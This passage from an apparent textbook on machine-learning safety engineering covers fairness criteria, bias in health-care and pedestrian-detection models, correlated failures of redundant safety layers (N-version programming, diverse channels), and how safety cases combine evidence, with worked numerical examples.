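The detector fails this test with 20%. For the hypothetical brake, it is better to apply the 99.5% requirement to every listed group, each of which then needs its own 600 encounters without a failure. Four age bands, each with and without a wheelchair, make eight groups, which need 4,800 encounters in total.

Another criterion, equal error rates, requires the model to have the same miss rate and false alarm rate for every group, within a stated tolerance. A detector that misses 20% of people in every group can satisfy this criterion, so the error rates themselves need a separate limit.

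Equal predictive value requires a model's warning to be equally likely to be right for every group, for example when a hospital's model warns that a patient has sepsis. This requirement usually conflicts with the requirement for equal error rates.

Suppose that 20% of older patients and 10% of younger patients on a ward have sepsis (the base rates). In both groups, the model detects 80% of sepsis cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of patients without sepsis, so its error rates are the same for both.

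| Per 1,000 patients in the group | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 200 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 160 | 80 |
| False alarms | 80 | 90 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 47% |

The younger group has fewer cases to find and more healthy patients who can trigger a false alarm. With a base rate $p$, a true-positive rate $t$ and a false-positive rate $f$, the predictive value is

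$$PPV=\frac{t\,p}{t\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

Better detection cannot close the gap. To raise the predictive value for younger patients to 67% while keeping the false-positive rate at 10%, the model would have to detect 180% of their cases, which is impossible. The developers could instead reduce the false-positive rate for younger patients to 4.4%, but then the error rates would no longer be equal. For any model that detects some cases, the conflict disappears only if the base rates are the same or the model raises no false alarms. Data Responsibly's *Fairness reader 2024* (2024), a university course reader, includes two standard papers on the subject, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) and Chouldechova (2017).

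### Choosing a criterion is a requirements decision

Training cannot remove the conflict, because it is arithmetical. Someone has to decide before training starts which criterion matters more, and the hazard analysis is the natural place to do so. If a missed case of sepsis can kill and a false alarm leads only to a blood test, the miss rate should be equally low for both groups. If each alarm leads straight to a dangerous operation, predictive value matters more, because 53% of the younger patients operated on would not need the operation, compared with 33% of the older ones.

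Most of the conflict doesn't arise for the pedestrian brake. When the detector reports a person who isn't there, there is no one to assign to a group, so testers can compare only miss rates across groups. They still have to choose between requiring similar miss rates and limiting the highest rate for any group.

Habibullah's thesis *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), based largely on interviews and surveys of practitioners, counts fairness among the important qualities of these systems but finds that teams lack standardised metrics for such qualities. In medicine, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) notes that there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking deployed models for biased results.

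### Predicting the wrong thing: a health-care algorithm

Bias can enter before anyone collects data, when developers choose what the model should predict. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to find patients for extra-care programmes. SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a slide deck on the case, reports that the algorithm was used on 70 million patients a year.

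The programmes were meant for people with complex health needs. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the algorithm calculated a risk score from insurance claims, and its inputs did not include race. Patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile were enrolled automatically. The hospital referred other patients' cases to their doctors if they scored above the 55th percentile.

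*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores with the patients' health, measured by active chronic conditions. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, whereas the two groups should have been about equally ill if the score reflected need.

The algorithm was biased because it predicted future health-care costs, which its developers used as a stand-in for health needs. The US health system spends less money on Black patients than on White patients who are equally ill. Suppose two women both have diabetes and heart failure. One sees a specialist every month, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other struggles to get appointments, and her care costs $7,000. An algorithm that predicts both figures perfectly still ranks the second woman lower, although she may need the extra care more.

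In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions for Millions*, a talk on the study, Obermeyer estimated that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Leaving race out of the inputs had not prevented the bias, because the difference was already in the costs.

Testing the model against its specification would not have exposed the problem either, because it predicted costs accurately. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable measure and cleared the model. In safety engineering terms, the component met a requirement that did not follow from the hazard, because a patient with a low predicted cost can still be seriously ill and go without care.

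*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre and may not hold elsewhere. It also reports that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was both fairer and more accurate. In this case, reducing bias did not require sacrificing accuracy, because the original target had been wrong.

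*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls this kind of error label bias and distinguishes it from modelling bias, which comes from the model's design. It gives the example of a stroke model that used colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury as predictors. These are not relevant to strokes but show that a patient uses a lot of health care, so the model may work less well for people who rarely see a doctor.

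### Which pedestrians detectors miss

A pedestrian detector has a better target, since its labels record whether a person is present, but its errors can still differ between groups. Brandao (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, tested the 24 best methods on a widely used benchmark and found that all of them missed children more often than adults.

Many of those methods are now outdated. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested eight deep-learning detectors, four general and four built for pedestrians, on 8,311 street images from four datasets. They counted only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and hardly hidden, so these people should have been fairly easy to detect. Two annotators independently labelled age group and apparent gender, and a third person settled disagreements. One dataset already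 had labels for skin tone.

In the final version of the study, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults on average. The gap widened at night. The test set had 591 children and 19,524 adults, but this imbalance does not explain the gap, which persisted when the researchers reduced the number of adults to as little as a fifth.

Li and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to size, because children take up less of the image and detectors miss small objects more often. The gap is still dangerous, because at 14.4 metres the hypothetical car needs to detect a small child as reliably as an adult, even though the child covers fewer pixels. The study's averages mix people at many distances, so a manufacturer would have to measure the miss rate for children at that distance separately.

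The choice of fairness criterion also affects which detector is preferred. Faster R-CNN, a general detector, missed 26% of children and about 5% of adults. PRNet, a detector built for pedestrians, missed 61% of children and 44% of adults. PRNet is fairer by the ratio between the groups' miss rates, but a worst-group requirement would favour Faster R-CNN, which is much safer for children.

Small samples can make a gap seem to disappear, because even a large difference can then fail a significance test. The average age gap over all eight detectors was about the same in rain (21.6 percentage points) as in dry weather (21.3). In rain, however, three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors no longer showed a statistically significant gap, and Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce bias. All the miss rates for children in rain are multiples of 5%, which suggests that the test included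 only about 20 of them.

### A skin-tone gap that did not last

The first version of the study, from 2023, also reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned people. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) publicised that figure and attributed the gap to training data containing more light-skinned people. In the final version, the average miss rates are 29.7% for dark-skinned and 30.2% for light-skinned people, and the difference is not significant.

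The early result came almost entirely from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, with gaps of 31 and 28 points. The other six had an average gap of 0.2 points. Both outliers missed exactly 38.78% of dark-skinned people, which suggests an error in processing the results. The final version does not show these large gaps. In dry weather, for instance, YOLOX missed 3.5% of dark-skinned people and 4.2% of light-skinned people.

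The revised figures do not rule out a difference by skin tone. Only 789 of the people in the test had dark skin, and all of them came from one dataset. At a miss rate of about 30%, the gap measured for a single detector has a margin of error of roughly 3.6 percentage points. A smaller gap, or one that appears only at night, could easily go unnoticed.

### Follow-up studies on posture and yielding

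Characteristics other than age, gender and skin tone can also affect detection. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. A program sorted the pedestrians by posture, using the marked positions of their joints.

At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of people on average. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people with their legs apart or bent, and 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind. The side view matters most for braking because it usually shows someone crossing the road. Hidden hips, knees or ankles raised the miss rate by about 21 points, while hidden heads raised it by about 5.

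A detector that handles a posture badly can disadvantage a particular group of people if they cannot change that posture, such as wheelchair users who always sit. The study did not measure wheelchair users, and Li and colleagues also left out disability because annotators cannot identify it consistently in pictures from a car. Evidence is therefore missing about people who may be at high risk.

Bias can also enter after detection, when software decides whether the car should stop. Some researchers propose using language models for such decisions. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 3,157 written descriptions of real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They added a detail about the person, such as gender or disability, and asked a language model whether the car should stop.

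In a text-only test with no vehicle, Qwen-3, a small open model, chose to stop in 92% of scenes with no mention of gender, 61% of scenes where the pedestrian was female and 10% where the pedestrian was paralysed. GPT-4o, a much larger model, almost always stopped, with differences of around half a percentage point. A car with an independent obstacle detector might brake regardless of the language model's output, and failing to stop in 8% of scenes with no mention of gender would make Qwen-3 unfit to drive even without the bias. But the experiment shows that perfect detection would not guarantee pedestrians equal protection, and that passing along a detail the decision doesn't need can create a hazard.

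Human drivers are a biased standard too. Yoldas and colleagues cite US research in which Black pedestrians waited about 30% longer for drivers to yield. The delay is unfair in itself and can become dangerous if people lose patience and step into traffic.

### Corrections before, during and after training

Before training, developers can change the data. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) found that face detection worked worst for Black people, and that leaving them out of the training data widened the disparity more than leaving out any other ethnic group. This is evidence that the composition of the data matters, although detecting faces is a different task from detecting pedestrians. The best correction is usually to collect more examples of the affected group, which takes time and money.

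Reweighting is cheaper. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 training pictures show the smaller group. If the developers count each of these five times and each of the others 0.56 times, both groups contribute equally to the loss. The cost is statistical noise, because the result now depends heavily on 1,000 pictures. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted pictures that would carry about as much information:

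$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum w_i)^2}{\sum w_i^2}\approx 3{,}600$$

Changing the data can also reduce one gap and widen another. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues further trained a general detector on pedestrian images, the gap for people with their legs together fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points at the strictest confidence threshold, but the gap between side and back views rose from 7.7 to 11.5 points. Developers therefore have to repeat the tests for every group after each correction.

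During training, developers can minimise the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. If $R_g(w)$ is the average loss for group $g$ with parameters $w$, they solve

$$\min_w\,\max_g\,R_g(w)$$

The training program repeatedly gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. This requires a group label for every training picture, so it cannot help a group that nobody has labelled. It can also raise the total number of errors. Suppose it reduces the miss rate for the smaller group of pedestrians from 20% to 12%, but raises the rate for everyone else from 5% to 7%. The average miss rate rises from 6.5% to 7.5%, and the detector no longer meets the 7% limit.

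After training, developers can lower the confidence threshold at which the system reacts. One general detector in the posture study missed 18.9% of people at a threshold of 0.25 and 5.5% with no threshold. The gap for people with their legs together fell from 12.1 to 4.6 percentage points, but it grew relative to the miss rate. Lowering the threshold also produces more false detections, which the study doesn't report. In a car, these cause more needless braking.

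A hospital can also set a separate threshold for each group, unless anti-discrimination law forbids it. A car can't do this directly, because it would need to recognise a child before deciding how much confidence to require. It could use a lower threshold for small bounding boxes at short range, which would help it detect children without having to classify them first. Li and colleagues suggest brightening dark images before detection, but did not test this.

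### Whether fairness belongs in safety engineering

Some engineers object that fairness and safety are different aims. Mohseni and colleagues list fairness beside safety, as a separate prerequisite for machine learning in sensitive fields. Safety work tries to reduce harm, while fairness concerns how harm and benefit are distributed. The aims can conflict, since a manufacturer could equalise miss rates by making the detector worse for the majority, which would put some people in more danger and make nobody safer. On this view, bias needs attention from lawyers and ethicists, who would apply their own criteria.

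The objection is right about equality as a goal in itself. It is much weaker against a worst-group requirement, which a manufacturer cannot meet by making anyone worse off. Safety engineers already look beyond average performance. They would reject a brake that fails on rainy nights even if it works well on sunny days, and they should also reject one that fails for children. The 20% miss rate is a hazard to the people it affects, whether or not the work of reducing it is called safety engineering.

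Engineers can still disagree about cases such as the retrained detector, which misses 75 pedestrians per 1,000 instead of 65 but spreads the risk more evenly. An engineer who wants to minimise total injuries would keep the original, unless the smaller group suffers much worse injuries when the car hits them. An engineer who thinks every pedestrian is entitled to a minimum level of protection would prefer the new version. The two engineers agree on the numbers, so measurement cannot settle their disagreement.

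Neither detector would meet a limit of 7% for every group. The manufacturer would then have to change something other than the training method, perhaps by fitting a sharper camera that captures children in more pixels, adding a radar that responds to any solid object, or lowering the speed near schools. These measures add expense or inconvenience, but they can protect the smaller group without putting the majority at greater risk.

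## Whether the layers fail independently

A radar protects the children a camera misses only if it doesn't miss them too. The usual argument for defence in depth, the use of several barriers against the same harm, assumes that this condition holds.

1. Every barrier fails in some cases.
2. Different barriers fail in different cases.
3. All the barriers therefore fail together much less often than any one of them fails alone.

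The first premise is safe to assume, since even a detector that meets the requirement for the hypothetical brake can miss one person in 200. The conclusion also depends on the second premise, which may be false for a given pair of barriers.

### What correlation does to the arithmetic

Suppose two barriers each fail in 1% of cases. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail in 1% of 1%, or one case in 10,000. If the failures have a correlation $\rho$, the joint rate is

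$$P_{\text{both}}=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the failure rate of each barrier, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. A correlation of 0 means the failures are independent, and 1 means the barriers fail in exactly the same cases. With $p=0.01$ and $\rho=0.3$, the joint failure rate is 0.0001 + 0.00297, or about 0.31%, which is about 31 times the rate for independent barriers. Once one barrier has failed, the other fails about 31% of the time instead of 1%.

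Correlation also reduces the benefit of improving the barriers. If engineers cut each barrier's failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, two independent barriers fail together 100 times less often, but two with a correlation of 0.3 fail together only about ten times less often.

The error from assuming independence grows with the number of barriers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if they are independent, and 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. Even if the techniques are otherwise independent, a single condition that defeats all ten in 1% of cases makes the joint failure rate at least 1%.

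Testing whether layers fail independently takes a lot of data. By the $3/n$ rule, it takes 30,000 encounters without a joint miss to show that the invented car's camera and radar together miss fewer than one person in 10,000. Testing the sensors separately takes only 600 encounters for the camera's one in 200 and 150 for the radar's one in 50, but multiplying those rates is valid only if the sensors fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify that assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak to take their place.

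### Twenty-seven programs for one job

The best-known test of the independence assumption concerns conventional software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer as correct. The method should give very high reliability from ordinary programs, provided that they fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the answers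 with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Programs that failed independently at the same rates would have produced only about 126 joint failures, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

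The results for individual pairs varied widely. One program from Virginia failed 323 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input. But the Californian program failed every time the Virginian one did, so using it as a backup for the Virginian one would have achieved nothing. Many other pairs had no failures in common.

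About half of the faults found affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification for these shared faults. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero.

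The experiment covered one problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Most of the students had little professional experience, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of the shared faults. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misstating what it had done. The result is strong evidence against assuming independence, but it does not show that diversity is useless. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) points out that experiments of this kind also found considerable benefits on average.

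The question is topical again because language models make programs easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to generate many versions from one specification. If one model writes them all, there is no obvious reason to expect their failures to be more independent than Knight and Leveson found in versions written by 27 people.

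### Why separate developers make the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee had turned this idea into a probability model in 1985. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods.

For each input $x$, let $\theta_A(x)$ be the share of all programs that could be written by method A that would fail on it. This is the input's difficulty for method A, and $\theta_B(x)$ is its difficulty for method B. On any one input, the model treats the two programs' failures as independent. The dependence arises because nobody knows which input will come next. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both programs fail is

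$$P_{\text{both}}=E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The first term is the product of the two average failure rates. The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If both teams use the same method, the covariance becomes the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative. Independence then holds only if every input is equally difficult.

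The invented car can illustrate both positive and negative covariance. Suppose 10% of encounters with pedestrians happen on wet nights, and the manufacturer can choose between two radars. Each misses one pedestrian in 50 overall, but they have different weaknesses.

| | Wet nights | All other conditions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses | 4.1% | 0.1% | 1 in 200 |
| Radar 1 misses | 11% | 1% | 1 in 50 |
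| Radar 2 misses | 0.2% | 2.2% | 1 in 50 |
| Camera and radar 1 both miss | 0.45% | 0.001% | 1 in 2,200 |
| Camera and radar 2 both miss | 0.008% | 0.002% | 1 in 36,000 |

If the sensors failed independently, both would miss in one of every 10,000 encounters. The car's joint miss rate is several times higher than that with radar 1 and several times lower with radar 2, although the two radars would look the same in a test of each sensor's average miss rate. Engineers should therefore choose a second sensor based on how well it performs in the conditions that are hardest for the first.

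Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, applies the same reasoning to hardware. If one of two identical emergency pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably stressful for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. Buying the pumps from different manufacturers may help even if the design is the same, because different manufacturers' tests leave different weaknesses in the pumps that pass.

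Engineers often use a simpler measure, the β-factor, which is the probability that a failure in one channel has a common cause that also makes the others fail. Littlewood cites older hardware data with values between 0.07 and 0.4. If the camera misses one encounter in 200, these values would give one joint miss in every 500 to 2,900 encounters. A camera and a radar differ more than two identical pumps do, so their joint misses should be rarer than that. Littlewood doubts that the β-factor stays constant. Improving each channel may remove the faults unique to it but leave the shared ones, so that a growing proportion of the remaining failures are joint.

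### Shared errors in learned models

Learned models have more in common than programs written by separate students, because developers often start from the same public data, network designs and pretrained parameters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were also highly correlated across companies. This matches Littlewood's worry about the β-factor, since better models may have fewer errors of their own but keep the ones they share.

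The 60% figure comes from text models answering questions, so it is not evidence about cameras. The evidence for pedestrian detectors is less direct. All 24 methods that Brandao tested missed children more often than adults. If a manufacturer combined several of them, every one would do worse on children than on adults, which is the positive covariance in Littlewood's model. Brandao did not measure how often two detectors missed the same child.

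Forced diversity can also work for learned models. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021), Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk compared image classifiers that differed in design, training method and data. The more the training of two classifiers differed, the less correlated their errors were. Changing only the random starting values is therefore a poor way to get an independent second model, although it is the easiest.

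A runtime monitor can be less independent of its detector than a second model. A distance score, for example, depends on the detector's own features, so both can fail on the same input, such as a person in a carnival costume. The monitor may still catch other errors, but engineers can't multiply its miss rate by the detector's to estimate how often both fail. They have to measure how often the monitor raises an alarm when the detector is wrong, under each condition that matters.

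### A complex channel and a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby found one arrangement in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. Like the Simplex architecture, it pairs a complex channel with one so simple that it may contain no faults. Their work grew out of the safety assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK. The station's primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, while the secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Either can shut down the reactor.

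Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel fails when needed. Let $p_B$ be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that its design would make it fail in at least one situation. Then

$$P(\text{system fails})\le p_A\,p_B$$

The proof takes three steps.

1. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect.
2. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does.
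3. Imperfection is a permanent property of the design, so it gives no information about whether the present situation is one that defeats the complex channel. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

Step 3 would not work with an ordinary failure rate for the simple channel. A failure of the simple channel suggests that the occasion is difficult, which makes the complex channel more likely to fail too.

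The people who assess the system don't know $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly, however, and a single doubt can affect both estimates. If the complex channel fails a test, they may wonder whether its developers misunderstood the requirements, and the simple channel may rest on the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term $C$ for the probability of a cause common to both:

$$P(\text{system fails})\le C+P_A P_B$$

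Here $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessors' estimates. With illustrative but plausible values of 1 in 100,000 for $C$, 1 in 1,000 for $P_A$ and 1 in 100 for $P_B$, the bound is 2 in 100,000. If the engineers made both channels ten times better, the product of $P_A$ and $P_B$ would fall to a hundredth of its earlier value, but the bound would only fall to about 1 in 100,000, because $C$ would not change. Littlewood and Rushby note that UK practice for nuclear systems limits claims about common causes to about 1 in 100,000.

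Littlewood and Povyakalo's alternative method multiplies the bounds claimed for $p_A$ and $p_B$ and adds the doubts about them. Suppose assessors are 95% confident that $p_A$ is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that $p_B$ is below the same figure. They can then be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later extended the work to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

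The bound suits a command checker better than a second sensor, because engineers can hope to prove that a short program never accepts a speed from which the car cannot stop. If the car has to work in heavy rain, a lidar that loses its range in such rain is certainly imperfect, so $p_B$ is 1 and the lidar does not lower the bound. The manufacturer can avoid this by excluding heavy rain from the operational design domain, provided the car can detect heavy rain. The bound covers only failures to act, not needless braking.

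### A wrong requirement defeats every barrier

On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. According to Littlewood and Rushby, two computers controlled the pumps that move fuel between tanks, and the system gave control to whichever it rated healthier. Both had known faults. The one it chose computed correct commands but could not send them to the pumps.

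A separate device independently detected that the fuel level was low. But the warning computer suppressed this alarm unless both control computers had failed, perhaps to prevent false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. The designers had misjudged how to tell whether a computer was healthy, and that mistake disabled both the backup computer and the alarm.

A scenario missing from a risk analysis has the same effect. On 19 September 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) reports that the flow of helium far exceeded the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis. Protection designed for that worst case can fail in a larger release even if every part works as specified.

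For the invented brake, suppose that the requirements define a pedestrian as a person on foot, and that the software for both camera and radar discards anything else. If $q$ is the share of encounters with people in wheelchairs, here one in 1,000, and the sensors are independent for everyone else, the joint miss rate is

$$q+(1-q)\,p_1p_2=0.001+0.999\times0.0001\approx0.0011$$

The car misses 11 people in 10,000 instead of one, and about ten of the 11 are in wheelchairs. A third sensor that uses the same definition would usually detect the other person, but it would miss everyone in a wheelchair whom the first two missed.

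The failure probabilities of engineering layers cannot be multiplied in the way that those of barriers sometimes can. Engineers cannot assume that the requirements, the architecture and the model each remove 99% of the danger, leaving only one part in a million. A barrier succeeds or fails separately in each encounter, so a second barrier may succeed when the first fails. But a requirement that omits wheelchair users is wrong in every encounter with one. The architects or the data team may notice the omission, but nobody can assume a 99% chance that they will.

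Engineering layers are still valuable because they determine the terms in the formula. Better data lower the miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a good choice of sensors reduces the covariance between the sensors' misses, and complete requirements reduce $q$. When most of the remaining misses come from an omission in the requirements, work on the requirements can prevent more misses than adding another sensor.

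Boeing made a similar judgement when it decided not to have separate teams write diverse versions of the 777's software. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), keeping the versions independent would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers, which is an important defence against wrong requirements. Airbus used diverse software on the A320, A330 and A340. Littlewood and colleagues know of no catastrophic failure attributed to software design faults in systems with diverse software, but they consider this weak evidence because little data is public.

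### When one safeguard weakens another

Boeing's decision avoided a conflict between two safeguards that would each have made sense alone. Safeguards for learned models can also conflict, and testing each one separately does not reveal the conflict.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) studies models that give no answer when their confidence is low. On five datasets of images and text, abstaining raised average accuracy but often widened the accuracy gap between groups. For some groups, accuracy fell on the cases the models still answered.

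Suppose a detector misses 5 of 100 people on foot and 20 of 100 people in wheelchairs. A monitor rejects the pictures with the lowest confidence, which for people on foot are mostly difficult pictures. For people in wheelchairs, the detector has learned a false rule, such as treating anything low with wheels as luggage, so it is confident when it is wrong and the monitor does not reject those pictures.

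| | People on foot | People in wheelchairs |
|---|---|---|
| Missed without a monitor | 5 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Pictures the monitor rejects | 10 | 20 |
| Misses among the rejected pictures | 4 | 2 |
| Missed in the accepted pictures | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 18 of 80 (22.5%) |

The gap grows from 15 to 21 percentage points. The monitor does not cause the detector to miss anyone new, and it prevents two silent misses of wheelchair users. But most of the outputs it rejects for that group are correct detections. A manufacturer who trusts the accepted outputs and raises the permitted speed would increase the danger to wheelchair users.

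Jones and colleagues also found that abstaining improved accuracy for every group when they first trained models to reach similar accuracy across groups. It therefore makes sense to correct the model's bias before adding a monitor based on confidence, and to report the monitor's results separately for each group.

Adversarial training can cause a similar problem. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, used it to train a network to resist small changes to photographs. The network recognised 93% of unaltered cars but only 65% of unaltered cats. When the photographs were altered to fool it, the figures were 67% and 17%. The training data contained equal numbers of each class, and ordinary training did not produce such large differences on unaltered photographs. The classes were kinds of object, so the result does not show that adversarial training would make a detector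 worse at recognising children or wheelchair users. But it gives a carmaker a reason to repeat the tests for each group of people after adversarial training, even if the original detector passed them.

Safeguards can also weaken each other through the people who rely on them. In the Tempe crash, the software delayed emergency braking partly to give the operator time to take control, while automation complacency weakened her supervision. Each safeguard was weaker because the other existed. Multiplying the failure rate of an alert operator by that of software designed to work alone would therefore not give the failure rate of the actual car.

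### The systems-safety criticism

Some safety researchers think these problems discredit the whole Swiss cheese model, which pictures safety layers as barriers with occasional holes. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue for systems safety, the school associated with Leveson. They classify the Swiss cheese model as an older model that assumes random failure. In their view, accidents arise from the way parts interact and can happen even when every part meets its specification.

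They also object to multiplying probabilities. Organisations often estimate a risk by multiplying several component failure rates, find that it is tiny, and then ignore it. The rates may come from the component's manufacturer and assume proper maintenance, which budget and schedule pressures tend to reduce. One organisational cause can then weaken several defences at once. In Kroll and colleagues' account of the Boeing 737 MAX, business pressure led the company to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem's record on a military aircraft was sufficient evidence. But the 737 MAX version had key differences that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed.

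Defenders of barriers can rightly reply that, in theory, the holes in the barriers need not be random. Dung and Mai use the Swiss cheese model to ask when the holes line up, and Littlewood's models replace random failure with difficulty that varies from case to case. The reply is less convincing in practice, because the covariance is hard to estimate and the formulas do not show which organisational pressures to include.

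The two approaches also address different stages of the work. Analysing interactions can reveal that an alarm works only if the computers it is meant to back up are working. Someone still has to give the aircraft an alarm that works without them, as the investigators of the A340 incident recommended. Kroll and colleagues prefer designs that remove a hazard, but no design can completely remove the hazard from a car that shares a street with pedestrians, so the car will need barriers.

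Engineers can combine the approaches by listing the conditions that could defeat each barrier and looking for overlaps. Dung and Mai did this by checking seven techniques for preventing catastrophes from advanced AI against seven general ways such techniques can fail. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these failure modes, although their analysis is theoretical and does not measure failure rates. The same exercise for the invented car could look like this.

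| Condition | Detector | Monitor using the detector's features | Radar for any solid object | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dark coat on a wet night | Fails | May fail | Works | May fail |
| A wheelchair user, whom the requirements omit | May fail | May fail | Works | Works |
| Loss of electrical power to the sensors | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| A driver who has learned to trust the brake | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
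| A child who steps out 5 metres ahead at 40 km/h | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late |

The monitor has the same weaknesses as the detector, so it adds less protection than testing it separately would suggest. The radar covers the conditions in which the camera is weakest, and the driver can respond to a power failure, but only if she is watching the road. No additional barrier of these kinds would save the child, because the car cannot stop in 5 metres. A lower speed beside parked cars would help, and would give every barrier in the table more time to work.

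## How a safety case combines the evidence from all layers

The invented car has a detector, a radar, a monitor and a driver, each with known weaknesses. Before the manufacturer can sell the car, someone has to write a safety case, which argues that the four together are safe enough. The safety case has to bring together different kinds of evidence, such as a hazard analysis, a test of 600 encounters and a proof about a short braking program, and no single formula combines them.

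### The parts of a safety case

The table takes one small fragment of the case for the pedestrian brake and splits it into its parts.

| Part | Meaning | Pedestrian brake |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that is either true or false | The detector reports a person standing in the lane 14.4 metres ahead in at least 99.5% of encounters |
| Context | The conditions under which the claim has to hold | Town streets by day and night, dry or in rain, at up to 40 km/h |
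| Argument | The reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim | 600 independent encounters without a failure put the failure rate below 0.5%, with 95% confidence |
| Evidence | Records that someone else can inspect | The test report and the log of how the team chose the encounters |
| Assumption | Something the argument needs but does not establish | The encounters in the test resemble those on the road |

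This claim supports a higher one, that the car stops short of any person standing in plain view in its lane. The higher claim also depends on the satisfaction argument that 14.4 metres is far enough for the car to stop. Engineers usually draw the structure as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. If a supplier changes the camera, an engineer can start at the detector's test report and follow the branches upwards to find every claim that has lost its support.

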